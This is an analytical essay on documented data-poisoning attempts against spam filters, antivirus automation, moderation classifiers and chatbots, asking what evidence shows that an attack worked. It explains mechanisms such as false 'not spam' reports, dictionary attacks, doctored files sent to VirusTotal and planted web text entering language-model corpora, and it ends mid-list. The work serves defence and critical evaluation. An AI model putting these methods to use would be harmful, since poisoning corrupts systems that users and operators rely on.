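# Data poisoning and corpus manipulation in the wild: the documented attempts and how to tell whether they worked

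## What has to be shown before a system can be called poisoned

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data a machine-learning system learns from so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. The first known attack dates to 2006, when researchers misled software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Spammers later tried something similar on mail filters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have widened the problem because their makers gather much of the training text from the open web, where anyone can publish.

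In March 2025, two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, claimed that the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites, had "infected" Western chatbots. Many others have repeated the claim, which appeared in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Their evidence was a chatbot audit, a study that puts a fixed set of questions to chatbots and codes the answers. According to the full text, which the AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces under the same title, ten chatbots gave 450 answers about 15 false claims. About a third of the answers repeated the false claim, and 56 linked to the network's own articles.

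Whether the chatbots were "infected" depends on what the word means. The network's text might have entered their training data and changed what they learned. They might instead have searched the web when NewsGuard asked, found the network's pages and summarised them. Or they might have picked up the same stories from Russian state media, which the network copies, and would have repeated them even if the network had never existed. Only the first would be data poisoning, and counting the chatbots' answers cannot by itself show that it happened.

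Sadeghi and Blachez refer first to "retrieved data" and later, in the full text, to saturating "AI training data." Others dropped the ambiguity between the two without adding evidence. The news outlet Meduza ran the headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The Alliance for Securing Democracy, in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, stated as fact that chatbot makers' training data now contains the network's content.

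### Evasion, inflated counts and planted search results

Vassilev and colleagues define a poisoning attack as one in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and crafts an input that an already trained model misclassifies. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of abuse defences at Google, describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several copies of the same attachment. He hid a list of reputable web domains in an earlier copy, where the filter would read it and the recipient would not. This was evasion, because the filter itself did not change. If he had poisoned the filter, its next version would have misclassified other people's mail too.

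In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in the app stores. Bursztein classifies this inflation of a raw count as data poisoning, which fits his broad usage of the term. It does not meet the stricter definition if the store only averages the ratings, because no model has learned from them. It could meet that definition if the store also trains a ranking or recommendation model on the ratings, but outsiders usually cannot find out whether it does.

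For chatbots, the most important distinction is between weights and retrieval. Weights are the numbers inside a model that are set during training and hold what it has learned. Retrieval means fetching web pages when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from, without changing the weights. Vassilev and colleagues list control of training data and control of the documents a model reads at runtime as separate attacker capabilities. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, coined the phrase "LLM grooming" for mass-publishing claims so that language models will repeat them. The phrase covers both routes, so readers can't tell from it alone which one is meant.

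### How a spam filter learns from its users

A simple filter assigns a number to each word, sender and link, adds up the numbers for an incoming message, and sends it to the spam folder if the total passes a threshold. Training sets the numbers so that the filter sorts a collection of messages in line with their known labels. Users supply many of the labels when they press "report spam" or "not spam".

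Suppose a phrase appears in 1,000 reported messages, 900 marked as spam and 100 as legitimate. If a spammer's accounts then report 2,000 more messages containing the phrase as legitimate, the count becomes 900 spam and 2,100 legitimate, and a filter trained naively on these reports will treat the phrase as a sign of legitimate mail.

An outsider can therefore influence the training data through the text of the mail and through the label. Neither affects the filter until the operator samples the reports, retrains the filter and releases the new version. Bursztein advises operators to cap how much any small group of users can contribute, to run the new filter beside the old one on the same traffic, and to hold back a set of curated cases that every new version must classify correctly. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one component may not change the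 verdict. Because all of this happens out of public view, a person who finds spam in the inbox cannot tell whether the sender poisoned the filter or merely evaded it.

### How a language model gets its text

For a language model, the process starts with a crawl, in which programs fetch and store web pages in bulk. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive run by a nonprofit. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds over 300 billion pages, adds 3 to 5 billion each month and omits pages behind a login, including much of social media. An outsider can get text into the crawl through their own site, a comment on someone else's article or an edit to a reference work.

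Developers then strip the pages to plain text and discard most of them. The rest, together with text from other sources, becomes the training corpus. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-first model, started with 2.30 billion documents from one Common Crawl release, of which 19.2 million passed the test for German and 1.87 million remained at the end. Removing duplicates alone cut the last batch roughly in half. That step is a serious obstacle for anyone who publishes the same article on dozens of sites. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) likewise keeps one copy from each cluster of near-identical pages and blocks domains already known as malicious. A developer can also remove a publisher by name. In *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the developers excluded the Pravda network's domains and believed they were the first to filter propaganda this way.

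Most filters look for clutter, though, so a well-formed falsehood can get through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planted comments on real crawled pages and ran the pages through an open filtering pipeline. Of the pages whose comments had made it into the extracted text, 5.5 per cent passed the filters with planted comments and 7.2 per cent with the original ones. The filters removed nearly all the pages in both cases, but they were hardly better at removing those with planted comments.

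In pretraining, the next stage, the model processes the corpus as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token, while the training program adjusts the weights to make the right one more probable. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. The model does not store a copy of the corpus, but it can sometimes reproduce a passage nearly word for word when given the opening, which researchers call memorisation. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an unusually open model, describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens and about 47 days of work on the largest version. Nothing can be added to the corpus once the developer has fixed it, so it contains nothing published after a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff.

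Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and human judgements of which answer is better. Olmo 3's developers spent about nine days on it. The data sets are far smaller and more carefully made, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may collect them from many people, so a hostile contributor could poison them too.

Finally, the developer may connect the assistant to a search engine. Anyone whose page ranks well for a question can then influence the answer within days, but loses that influence when the page drops out of the index. This influence is easiest to gain in a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published so little that poor sources dominate the results. By contrast, text learned in training takes months to reach the assistant, and deleting the page does not remove it from the model's weights.

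In the NewsGuard audit, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the audit appeared on 6 March. That is too little time for an article to pass through a crawl, filtering and a training run on anything like Olmo 3's schedule, so the chatbot was using a search result, at least in that answer.

### The evidence chain

Saying that a system was successfully poisoned involves seven claims, from the attempt to its effect on users. Each can be true without the next one being true.

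There must have been an attempt, meaning that somebody produced material that could alter a system. Anybody can see such material on the web, but only the operator sees a batch of false spam reports. The Pravda network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. That figure doesn't show whether the articles reached or altered any system, though people tend to mistake volume for success.

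Showing intent requires separate evidence, such as a contract, an internal plan or a statement by the people in charge. Journalists and investigators sometimes obtain such evidence, but often nobody outside the operation does. Analysts then infer from low readership that pages with hardly any human visitors must be meant for machines. That may be true, but the website may also have tried to attract human readers and failed.

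To show that planted text entered the data, an investigator has to find it in the crawl or in the pool of user reports. Outsiders can, in principle, search Common Crawl, but *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) mentions an earlier study that covered only 1 per cent of its files because it lacked the hardware to process more. Crawls that AI companies run for themselves are closed to outsiders. A crawler also may not store everything a visitor sees. Graf and colleagues checked automated web advertisements and found that their content never reached the extracted text, because Common Crawl stores a page before its advertisements load.

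Text has survived filtering if it is in the finished corpus. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) sorts models into proprietary ones, open-weight ones and a small group whose developers release everything, including the data. Any researcher with enough storage can search the corpus of a model in that last group, but only the developer can check the others. The most common error in the subject is probably to assume that text in a crawl is also in a model's training data. That assumption would be wrong for more than nine in ten of the German pages in that release, which never reached the corpus.

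The next step is to show that the model learned from the planted text. The best evidence is a comparison between two models that differ only in whether their training data included that text, but only someone able to train models can make this comparison. If the weights are open, an outsider can at least test whether the model completes the planted wording with search switched off. It is not enough to show that the model can repeat the claim, because it may have learned it elsewhere. The Pravda network mostly republishes existing material, so a model may have learned the story from the original or from a fact-check that repeated it to refute it.

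Showing that planted text changed a base model does not show that it changed the answers people get, because they use an assistant that has also been through post-training. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. When one in a thousand training tokens was planted, their largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points before post-training, but by less than 3 after it. Whether post-training would reduce the effect as much in far larger commercial models is unknown. Showing that an answer changed also requires knowing what the system would have said without the attack. Anyone can question a chatbot, but almost nobody outside the developer has an unpoisoned version to compare it with, so people report how often it repeats a planted claim as if it would never have done so otherwise.

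Only the operator's logs show users' exposure to the false claims. An audit cannot replace them, because all its questions concern those claims, and a third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a malicious user trying to obtain misinformation. The finding that a third of test answers were false therefore does not show that a third of the answers people receive are false.

The chain is shorter for retrieval because it does not include corpus filtering or learning. The evidence has to show that the search engine indexed the page, the chatbot fetched it and the answer relied on it. Source links make it easy to see that the chatbot fetched a page, but they do not establish that the answer relied on it. NewsGuard also recorded an answer that correctly debunked a claim and still listed three Pravda articles among its sources.

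### An invented case with numbers

Suppose a group publishes 200,000 pages on its own sites to spread 40 false claims. The table below uses the 5.5 per cent survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured for pages with comments in one pipeline, but only to keep the scale realistic. The other figures are made up.

| Step | Pages | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 200,000 | |
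| Captured in the crawl | 60,000 | 30% |
| Kept after filtering | 3,300 | 5.5% |
| Continued nearly word for word by the base model | 33 | 1% |

Whether 3,300 pages is a lot depends on the language. They would be about 0.18 per cent of the 1.87 million German pages in the example above, but a much smaller share in English, which has far more pages. Graf and colleagues raise the same worry about languages with little text online.

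Now a tester asks the finished chatbot about each claim in ten different wordings, 400 questions in all. It repeats the false claim 60 times (15 per cent) with search on and 24 times (6 per cent) with search off. The developer also has an otherwise identical model that was trained without the group's pages. With search off, that model repeats the claims 20 times (5 per cent). So 5 of the 15 percentage points would have been there anyway, because the claims circulate elsewhere or the model guesses badly. Search adds 9 points, and training on the planted pages adds 1 point, or four answers.

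Even those four could be due to chance, because the scores of two identical models answering 400 questions each would differ with a standard deviation of about six answers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point, the tester would need about 8,000 questions per model, and more if the ten wordings of a claim tend to succeed or fail together. A press release could still accurately say that the group published 200,000 pages and that the chatbot repeats its claims 15 per cent of the time, and most readers would conclude that the pages had poisoned the model.

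### Intent and effect

Evidence of what somebody wanted does not show what happened, or vice versa. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". They present their audit as validating his promise. The speech is decent evidence of Dougan's own hopes but weaker evidence about the network, which a Crimean IT company administers, according to French investigators cited in the full text. The chatbots in the audit would have given the same answers if Dougan had not spoken at the conference.

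Text can also affect a model without anyone intending it to. A joke, an honest mistake or state propaganda written for human readers may end up in a corpus and alter a model trained on it. Under the definition used here, that is bad data rather than poisoning, although the user gets the same wrong answer. A developer who finds such text will want to remove it regardless of the author's motives. A government that wants to sanction the publisher has to prove the motive, but may have a case even if no model ever learned from the text.

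## Attacks on spam filters and malware detectors

The best-documented attempts to poison a deployed model targeted Gmail's spam filter. Bursztein reported in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to skew the filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers wanted their own mail to reach inboxes, unlike people who misuse report buttons to take down a rival's content or who buy fake ratings.

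Google can see which account sent each report, when, and about which message. It can also check what else those accounts do and test whether a batch of reports would change the filter. Outsiders can't see any of this, so they can't confirm the four attempts, but Google was well placed to spot them and had little to gain by making them up.

Bursztein does not give the number of reports or accounts, or explain how Google told the spammers' reports from honest mistakes. He also doesn't say whether the reports got into the training data, whether they changed any version of the filter, or whether more spam reached users. He was writing a general overview and deliberately avoided technical detail, so these omissions are not evidence that the attempts failed or that they worked. The post is good evidence of attempts and fairly good evidence of intent, but it does not show that the reports entered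 the training data or had any effect.

*The War Against Spam*, an older Google paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, helps to explain why anyone would fake these reports. Clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons fed into a reputation score for each sender, and mail from senders with very low scores went straight to the spam folder. The clicks also supplied labels for the program that learned new filtering rules. But many users rarely or never pressed the buttons, and a large number hardly ever looked in their spam folders. There were therefore few honest "not spam" reports to outweigh false ones.

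Another large webmail provider had the same problem as Gmail. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of its voting data and found that spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" from hijacked accounts. Their detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts as possibly compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent. If that rate is the share of honest accounts flagged by mistake, it would mean 170,000 errors for every 100 million honest accounts, so the 1.1 million is best read as a rough figure. They also make a stronger claim than Bursztein about the effect, writing that the votes caused filters to mislabel spam as legitimate, which let the spammers' addresses keep sending for longer.

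### How false reports change a word's score

Gmail's filter is secret and much more complicated than a list of word scores, but a simple public formula shows what false reports can do. It comes from SpamBayes, a filter that people had downloaded over 700,000 times by 2008. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues set it out in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Let S be the share of spam messages that contain a word, and G the share of good messages that contain it. Then:

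score = S / (S + G)

A score near 1 means the word indicates spam, and a score near 0 means it indicates good mail. Suppose the operator trains on 10,000 spam and 10,000 good messages, and a spammer's accounts then add 1,000 false "not spam" reports about messages containing the word. The last row of the table shows the result if the operator limits each reporter's contribution and so discards nine in ten of the false reports.

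| Training data | Spam with the word | Good mail with the word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 900 of 10,000 | 10 of 10,000 | 0.99 |
| With 1,000 false reports | 900 of 10,000 | 1,010 of 11,000 | 0.50 |
| With the 100 that pass the limit | 900 of 10,000 | 110 of 10,100 | 0.89 |

The middle row is worse for the filter than it looks, because SpamBayes ignores any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. A word that scores 0.89 counts against the sender, so lowering its score to 0.50 removes that evidence. SpamBayes judges a message by up to 150 of the words that most strongly indicate spam or legitimate mail, so one word rarely determines the result. A spammer would have to shift the scores of many words, which happens anyway when the reported messages are all copies of the same advertisement.

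The limit works less well for a new word, such as the name of a product that spammers have just started to sell. If the word appears in 9 spam messages and no good ones, its score starts close to 1. The 100 false reports that get past the limit bring it down to about 0.08, so the filter now treats the word as a sign of good mail. According to Taylor and colleagues, a shortage of honest labels does the most harm when a spam campaign is new.

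A limit per account also fails if the attacker has enough accounts. If a thousand hijacked accounts each submit one report, each report looks like a user correcting a mistake. Bursztein suggests giving less weight to each further report from the same user, but this doesn't help when every account reports only once. Ramachandran and colleagues instead used clustering, which groups similar accounts so that an operator can deal with the whole group.

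The other two checks on Bursztein's list test the trained filter rather than the reports. In the first, the operator runs the new filter beside the old one on the same mail, and sees that messages with the new product's name have moved from the spam folder to the inbox. The operator still has to find out whether the change is wrong, because a name that only spammers used last month may now belong to a real shop. The second check, a fixed test set, settles that question for any message in the set, since someone has already checked its label, but the set can't include messages from a campaign that began after the operator assembled it.

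### The SpamBayes experiment

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues used SpamBayes to test an attack that gets good mail marked as spam, the reverse of the attack on Gmail. In their scenario, the attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels them as spam, so the attacker does not need to file any false reports. The next round of training raises the spam scores of those words, and good mail starts to land in the spam folder. A user who keeps losing real messages may switch the filter off, which also lets the attacker's advertisements through.

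The researchers used a public collection of email built around messages from the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, about 1 per cent of the training set. The filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail when the attack messages used a vocabulary of 90,000 words taken from online discussion groups.

The 1 per cent figure understates the attack's size because each attack message was very long. When attack messages made up 2 per cent of the total, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An operator might overlook the attack when counting messages but would notice it when measuring the amount of text.

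A second version of the attack aims to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses what words the message will contain and sends spam containing them. When the attacker guessed half the words and sent 100 messages to an inbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified the target message 32 per cent of the time.

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that tests each incoming message before the filter learns from it. They trained one small filter with the message and another without it, then compared how well the two sorted a set of known mail. In a small trial, the defence caught every message stuffed with a dictionary and raised no false alarms. It failed against the second attack because the message the attacker wanted to block had not arrived yet, so it could not be among the known mail.

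The laboratory experiment used a real filter and real mail, but the researchers chose what went into the training set, which a spammer would have had to influence from outside. They also noted that some filters, such as SpamAssassin, use the learned component as only one part of a larger system. The experiment shows that a small number of messages could ruin a filter of this type, but it is not evidence that anyone did this to a working mail service. The researchers expected that attack messages labelled as good mail could be more powerful and put spam in the inbox. Spammers later tried to supply such labels to Gmail.

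### Padding spam with innocent words

Some spammers pad their messages with innocent words, such as a paragraph copied from a news story. This resembles the dictionary attack but is mostly evasion, like the list of reputable domains hidden in a Gmail attachment. Enough innocent words can outweigh the advertisement without changing any of the filter's scores, so Nelson and colleagues do not count padding as an attack on training.

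Padding can still affect training later. If recipients report the padded message as spam, the innocent words in it get slightly higher spam scores, which is a weak form of the dictionary attack. If they don't report it, the opposite can happen. Taylor and colleagues warned that when fewer than half of the recipients label a new kind of spam, careless sampling could put most of it into the training data as good mail. Spam that evaded the current filter would then corrupt the training data for the next one. Calling this poisoning would require evidence that the spammer was counting on that effect, and most spammers who pad their messages probably just want that batch delivered.

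### The files that misled Microsoft

Antivirus companies also learn from files that strangers send them. A traditional antivirus product recognises malware by signatures, which are patterns that match known malicious files. New files arrive too fast for people to examine them all, so companies automate much of the work, share samples and look at one another's verdicts. Many samples pass through VirusTotal, a Google service that checks suspicious files against many companies' products and shares the results. An attacker can upload a misleading file there, much as a spammer can submit a misleading report.

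Two Microsoft researchers described a poisoning attack on the company's antivirus product in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013). They report that on 7 March 2013 the product began to flag three harmless programs as malware, including an installer for a Brother printer. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected it within eight hours and then found that its systems had received hundreds of altered clean files the day before the false alarms began. Somebody had inserted fragments of antivirus companies' own detection patterns into them.

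The slides for the talk *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) explain how the error spread. The sender submitted about 300 such files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Microsoft's automated system mistook them for disguised malware and wrote a signature that matched the clean code in the files rather than the inserted fragments. Genuine programs on customers' computers contained the same code, so the product flagged those too. A partner company copied the signature and made the same mistake.

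The Microsoft case is much stronger evidence of an effect than anything published about Gmail. The operator found the planted files, traced the faulty signature to them and knew that customers had been harmed. The timing also fits, since the files arrived one day before the false alarms. It is less certain that the case counts as data poisoning, because a program that writes signatures is not clearly a trained model. But Vassilev and colleagues classify the 2006 attack on worm signatures as poisoning, and by that standard the Microsoft case qualifies.

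Microsoft never established the sender's purpose. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the sender was looking for holes in the automation, in which case the printer owners may have been accidental victims. From late April they saw about 2,000 more crafted files, which were junk rather than altered programs and nearly caused another false alarm. They also searched three months of records for signs that someone had used the weakness against a chosen victim, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

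Two of the crafted files turned up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. This is a problem for any operator who relies on a fixed test set, because a product scores higher if it makes the mistake that the attacker wanted on a planted file. Microsoft's countermeasures included a check for crafted clean files and stricter signatures for its automated system. Batchelder and Jia also wanted companies to vouch for where they got the samples they shared.

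### The allegation against Kaspersky

Two years later, two former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab claimed it was behind attacks of this kind. Menn (2015) reported their account, without naming them, in the Reuters story *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*. The former employees said that Kaspersky's engineers had inserted bad code into common software files and sent the files anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rivals' products would flag the clean originals. They said some of the attacks were ordered by the co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, who was angry that smaller companies were copying his work.

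Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said it had itself been a victim in 2012. The company said an unknown party had tricked it into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam, according to the fuller Reuters story in iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*.

Avast and AVG had also seen doctored files. Avast found a large range of altered network drivers, and its chief operating officer suspected malware writers who wanted to have some fun with the industry. AVG's former chief technology officer said bad samples had arrived in waves, usually four a year for about four years, ending in early 2013. Batchelder recalled the printer incident but had told his staff not to try to identify the culprit. Microsoft, Avast and AVG would not comment on the claim that Kaspersky was responsible, and Reuters had no evidence linking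 Kaspersky to the printer attack.

The former employees said the campaign peaked between 2009 and 2013, which fits AVG's dates, but this is weak support because the dates would fit any other culprit just as well. They also declined to describe any particular attack in detail, so nobody could compare their story with a file that a victim had kept. Several companies' accounts make it very likely that somebody was planting doctored files, but the claim that Kaspersky did it rests on two anonymous witnesses.

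Kaspersky had openly carried out a milder test in 2010. According to a presentation by one of its analysts, it told VirusTotal that it regarded ten harmless files as malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 companies had declared them dangerous. Kaspersky later said it had uploaded 20 files and had given them all to the media afterwards. The test suggests that a false label from a trusted source could spread widely. It also shows that Kaspersky had a grievance against copycats, but not that the company went on to doctor files in secret.

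Copying may not explain all of the 14 verdicts. Boris Sharov, chief executive of Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar test in which his company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory. Seven products flagged the files almost at once, although Dr.Web had never called them malicious. Within a week, half of the antivirus products had flagged them. The first seven can't have been copying Dr.Web, so some products may have found an altered file suspicious, and others may then have copied them. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone. He argued that a company that analyses every file for itself can't be fooled this way.

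Better lists of clean files offer some protection against such attacks. VirusTotal (2015) reported in February on a scheme that marks files from trusted software makers, drops mistaken detections from the count and tells the antivirus companies concerned. After one week, with Microsoft as the only participant, it had fixed over 6,000 false positives. The figure doesn't show how common attacks were, because antivirus products produce many false positives without being attacked.

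### The ransomware variants on VirusTotal

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case that people often cite as poisoning of malware detectors in the wild. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reproduces the case under "Ingest Poisoning" and credits researchers at the security company McAfee with finding it. They noticed that a set of samples from one ransomware family all had the same compile time, the recorded moment when a program file was created. Someone had used a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce many variants of an original file. Some of the variants would not run, but antivirus products still classified them as members of the family.

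There is good evidence that somebody made the variants on purpose, since identical compile times would be an odd coincidence. The evidence that the variants poisoned any detector is much weaker. A detector already trained on the family could flag a variant because it contains leftover pieces of the original code, without any change to the detector's model. To show an effect, researchers would need to find other files that a product classified differently after training on the variants, as Microsoft did with the printer software. The verdicts may also have been correct, since a detector could reasonably label a broken copy of ransomware as ransomware.

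We also can't tell the purpose from the uploads alone. Someone might upload hundreds of variants to corrupt training data, or to prepare an evasion attack by finding out which variants escape detection.

Laboratory work has since tested the step that the ransomware case leaves open. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues inserted small malicious patterns into harmless programs so that antivirus engines would flag them. Many developers of machine-learning detectors label their training data using such engines, often through VirusTotal, so their detectors would learn to classify harmless programs as malicious. The method resembles the attack on Microsoft, but the researchers also tested its effect on a trained classifier. Their work makes this kind of poisoning more plausible, though it does not report an attack by anyone else.

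Attackers also use VirusTotal to mislead people directly. In June 2026 The Hacker News reported that a campaign to spread malware aimed at cryptocurrency users had abused VirusTotal comments and used fake reviews and paid posts on news websites. This would be data poisoning only if the attackers also intended a detector to learn from the comments.

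## Crowds against moderation systems and chatbots that learn from users

Unlike the spammers who attacked Gmail, the people in this section mostly announced their aims on public forums, and much of the result appeared on public websites. This makes their attempts and intentions easier to establish, but it is just as hard to find out whether a model learned anything from them.

### Microsoft's Tay

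Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Users sent Tay racist and other offensive messages, and it soon began tweeting similar things. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, by which time Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

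Microsoft's first emailed statement, quoted by Snopes (2016), called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. PCWorld noted that he did not say how the attack worked. The vulnerability could have been in a part of Tay unrelated to learning.

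The best-documented route was the command "repeat after me", which made Tay tweet whatever the user wrote next. A journalist who searched Tay's tweets in 2016 found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written (the AI Incident Database reproduces the report). The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) blamed this function and Microsoft's poor testing rather than the AI's learning. Getting Tay to repeat a sentence is neither poisoning nor evasion, because the function worked as designed and nothing inside Tay had to change.

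The command doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive tweets. The same report described an unremarkable conversation in which a user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Jezebel's *How Microsoft's teen Twitter bot turned into a racist nightmare* likewise attributed some tweets to the built-in command and others to the bot itself. Another report in the AI Incident Database went further and claimed that Tay began by repeating the trolls and then "learned" to say such things unprompted.

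An unprompted tweet shows that Tay could produce offensive text, but not where the text came from. Tay may have learned it by storing something another user sent a few hours earlier. It may also have come from the text Microsoft used to build Tay before the launch, which some critics at the time thought the company had filtered badly. Or Tay may have combined ordinary words into nonsense that happened to be offensive. Staff, including comedians, also wrote some of Tay's material, according to a news report quoted in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020).

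To show that Tay had learned the Gervais line, someone would have to find the earlier message it came from, or show that Tay had answered the same question differently before the trolls arrived. None of these accounts includes either kind of evidence. "Many" of the offensive tweets were copies and at least a few were not, but none of the accounts gives a count, so the proportions that Tay repeated and learned are unknown.

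Microsoft put a patched version of Tay online on 30 March and withdrew it when the bad behaviour returned. The behaviour may have returned because Tay had kept what the trolls taught it, or because its original training text was the problem.

Tay is nevertheless the standard example of a chatbot that users corrupted. The story is short, comes with screenshots and seems to have Microsoft's confirmation. The BBC's *Tay* reported that the apology had made clear that Tay's views were "a result of nurture, not nature", which went further than Lee's explanation. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) stated as fact that Tay had trained on the hostile messages, and *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) used the case to illustrate a lack of safeguards against data poisoning. These accounts may be right, but the public evidence establishes only that users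 tried to corrupt Tay and that it posted offensive tweets, so it is not a proven case of poisoning through conversation.

### Operation Google

In September 2016, Google's subsidiary Jigsaw publicised Conversation AI, a project to detect abusive comments automatically. On 22 September a user of /pol/, 4chan's politics board, posted a plan called "Operation Google". Users were to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies and products, such as "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews, and spread the new usage on social media.

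In *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, Couts inferred from comments on the board that users wanted to trick Google's AI into linking the code words with the slurs, so that Google would end up censoring its own name. Some users doubted this would work, because the AI could tell from context which meaning a writer intended. According to the New Statesman, they settled for turning the brand name into an insult as revenge.

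Many news reports described the code as a way to get abuse past a filter. That would be evasion, which works only until the filter learns the code. The original plan was to poison the filter, which would work only if the filter learned the code so crudely that it also flagged harmless mentions of Google. The same tweet could serve either purpose, so the tweets alone don't show which one a writer had in mind.

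*A Longitudinal Measurement Study of 4chan's Politically Incorrect Forum* (Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues, 2016) measured the campaign's scale. On 22 September the word "Google" appeared on the board at more than five times its usual rate and "Skype" at almost double. The burst was over by 26 September, though both words stayed somewhat more common than before. The board's use of the slurs did not noticeably fall, so users were adding the code words rather than replacing the slurs with them.

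The campaign had little visible effect on Twitter. The most popular of its proposed hashtags peaked on 23 September, when it appeared in five of the 3.3 million tweets in the researchers' sample. Counting hashtags misses people who used the code words without them, and there were certainly some. In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) found 1,048 hateful examples among the tweets they labelled by hand, and found that use of the code peaked around 4 October. They kept labelling until they had similar numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, so their figures don't show how common the code was. Hine and colleagues concluded that the operation succeeded mostly as propaganda, through the press coverage it received.

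Even a much larger campaign on Twitter might not have affected the classifier. SiliconANGLE (2016) reported on the day the campaign began that Jigsaw had trained Conversation AI on 17 million comments from the New York Times and 130,000 snippets of discussion from Wikipedia's parent organisation, with panels of ten people judging the text. Neither source included posts from 4chan or Twitter. Some months later, a demonstration website for Perspective, the scoring service that came out of the project, opened a second possible route for poisoning. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, noticed that visitors could send feedback on a score. They inferred that the model learned from this feedback and that false feedback could poison it, but tested neither point.

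Whether a campaign's posts enter the training set matters more than how many there are, as the word-score formula from the spam section illustrates. Suppose a training set holds 1,000,000 harmless comments, of which 2,000 mention Google, and 100,000 abusive ones, of which 20 do. The word's score is about 0.09, so it counts as a sign of a harmless comment. If the campaign got another 180 abusive comments with the word into the set, the score would rise to 0.50, and the word would no longer count as a sign of either kind. Millions of tweets that nobody added to the set would leave the score at 0.09. These numbers are invented, and Perspective's model was more complicated than this formula.

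The plan was not absurd, at least against a crude filter, because a classifier that had learned the code could have flagged innocent people. Couts thought that Conversation AI was sophisticated enough to tell coded and ordinary uses apart, but cited no test. Magu and colleagues trained a simple classifier for this task, using only the words in each tweet. It was right about 79 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 harmless tweets. At that error rate, a platform would have hidden about a quarter of all ordinary tweets about Skype calls.

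No public evidence shows that Operation Google changed any classifier. Outsiders also could not have ruled out a change later. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions or publishing a change log. Couts also pointed out that Google Search did not use Conversation AI, so even a poisoned model would not have removed the company's name from search results.

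### Mass reporting

In mass reporting, a group of accounts files false complaints about the same post or person to get it removed. Bursztein calls the wider practice feedback weaponisation: abusing a feedback channel so that a system treats good content as abusive. His examples include the one-star campaign against CNN's app and a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Other attackers want revenge or to cover their tracks. Some buy fake likes for an innocent person's photo, hoping the platform will penalise the owner. Bursztein therefore warns operators not to assume that whoever benefits from fake engagement paid for it.

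Whether false complaints poison a model depends on what the platform does with them. Some possible designs:

- A rule hides any post that receives, say, 50 complaints. The attackers need 50 accounts, and no model is involved.
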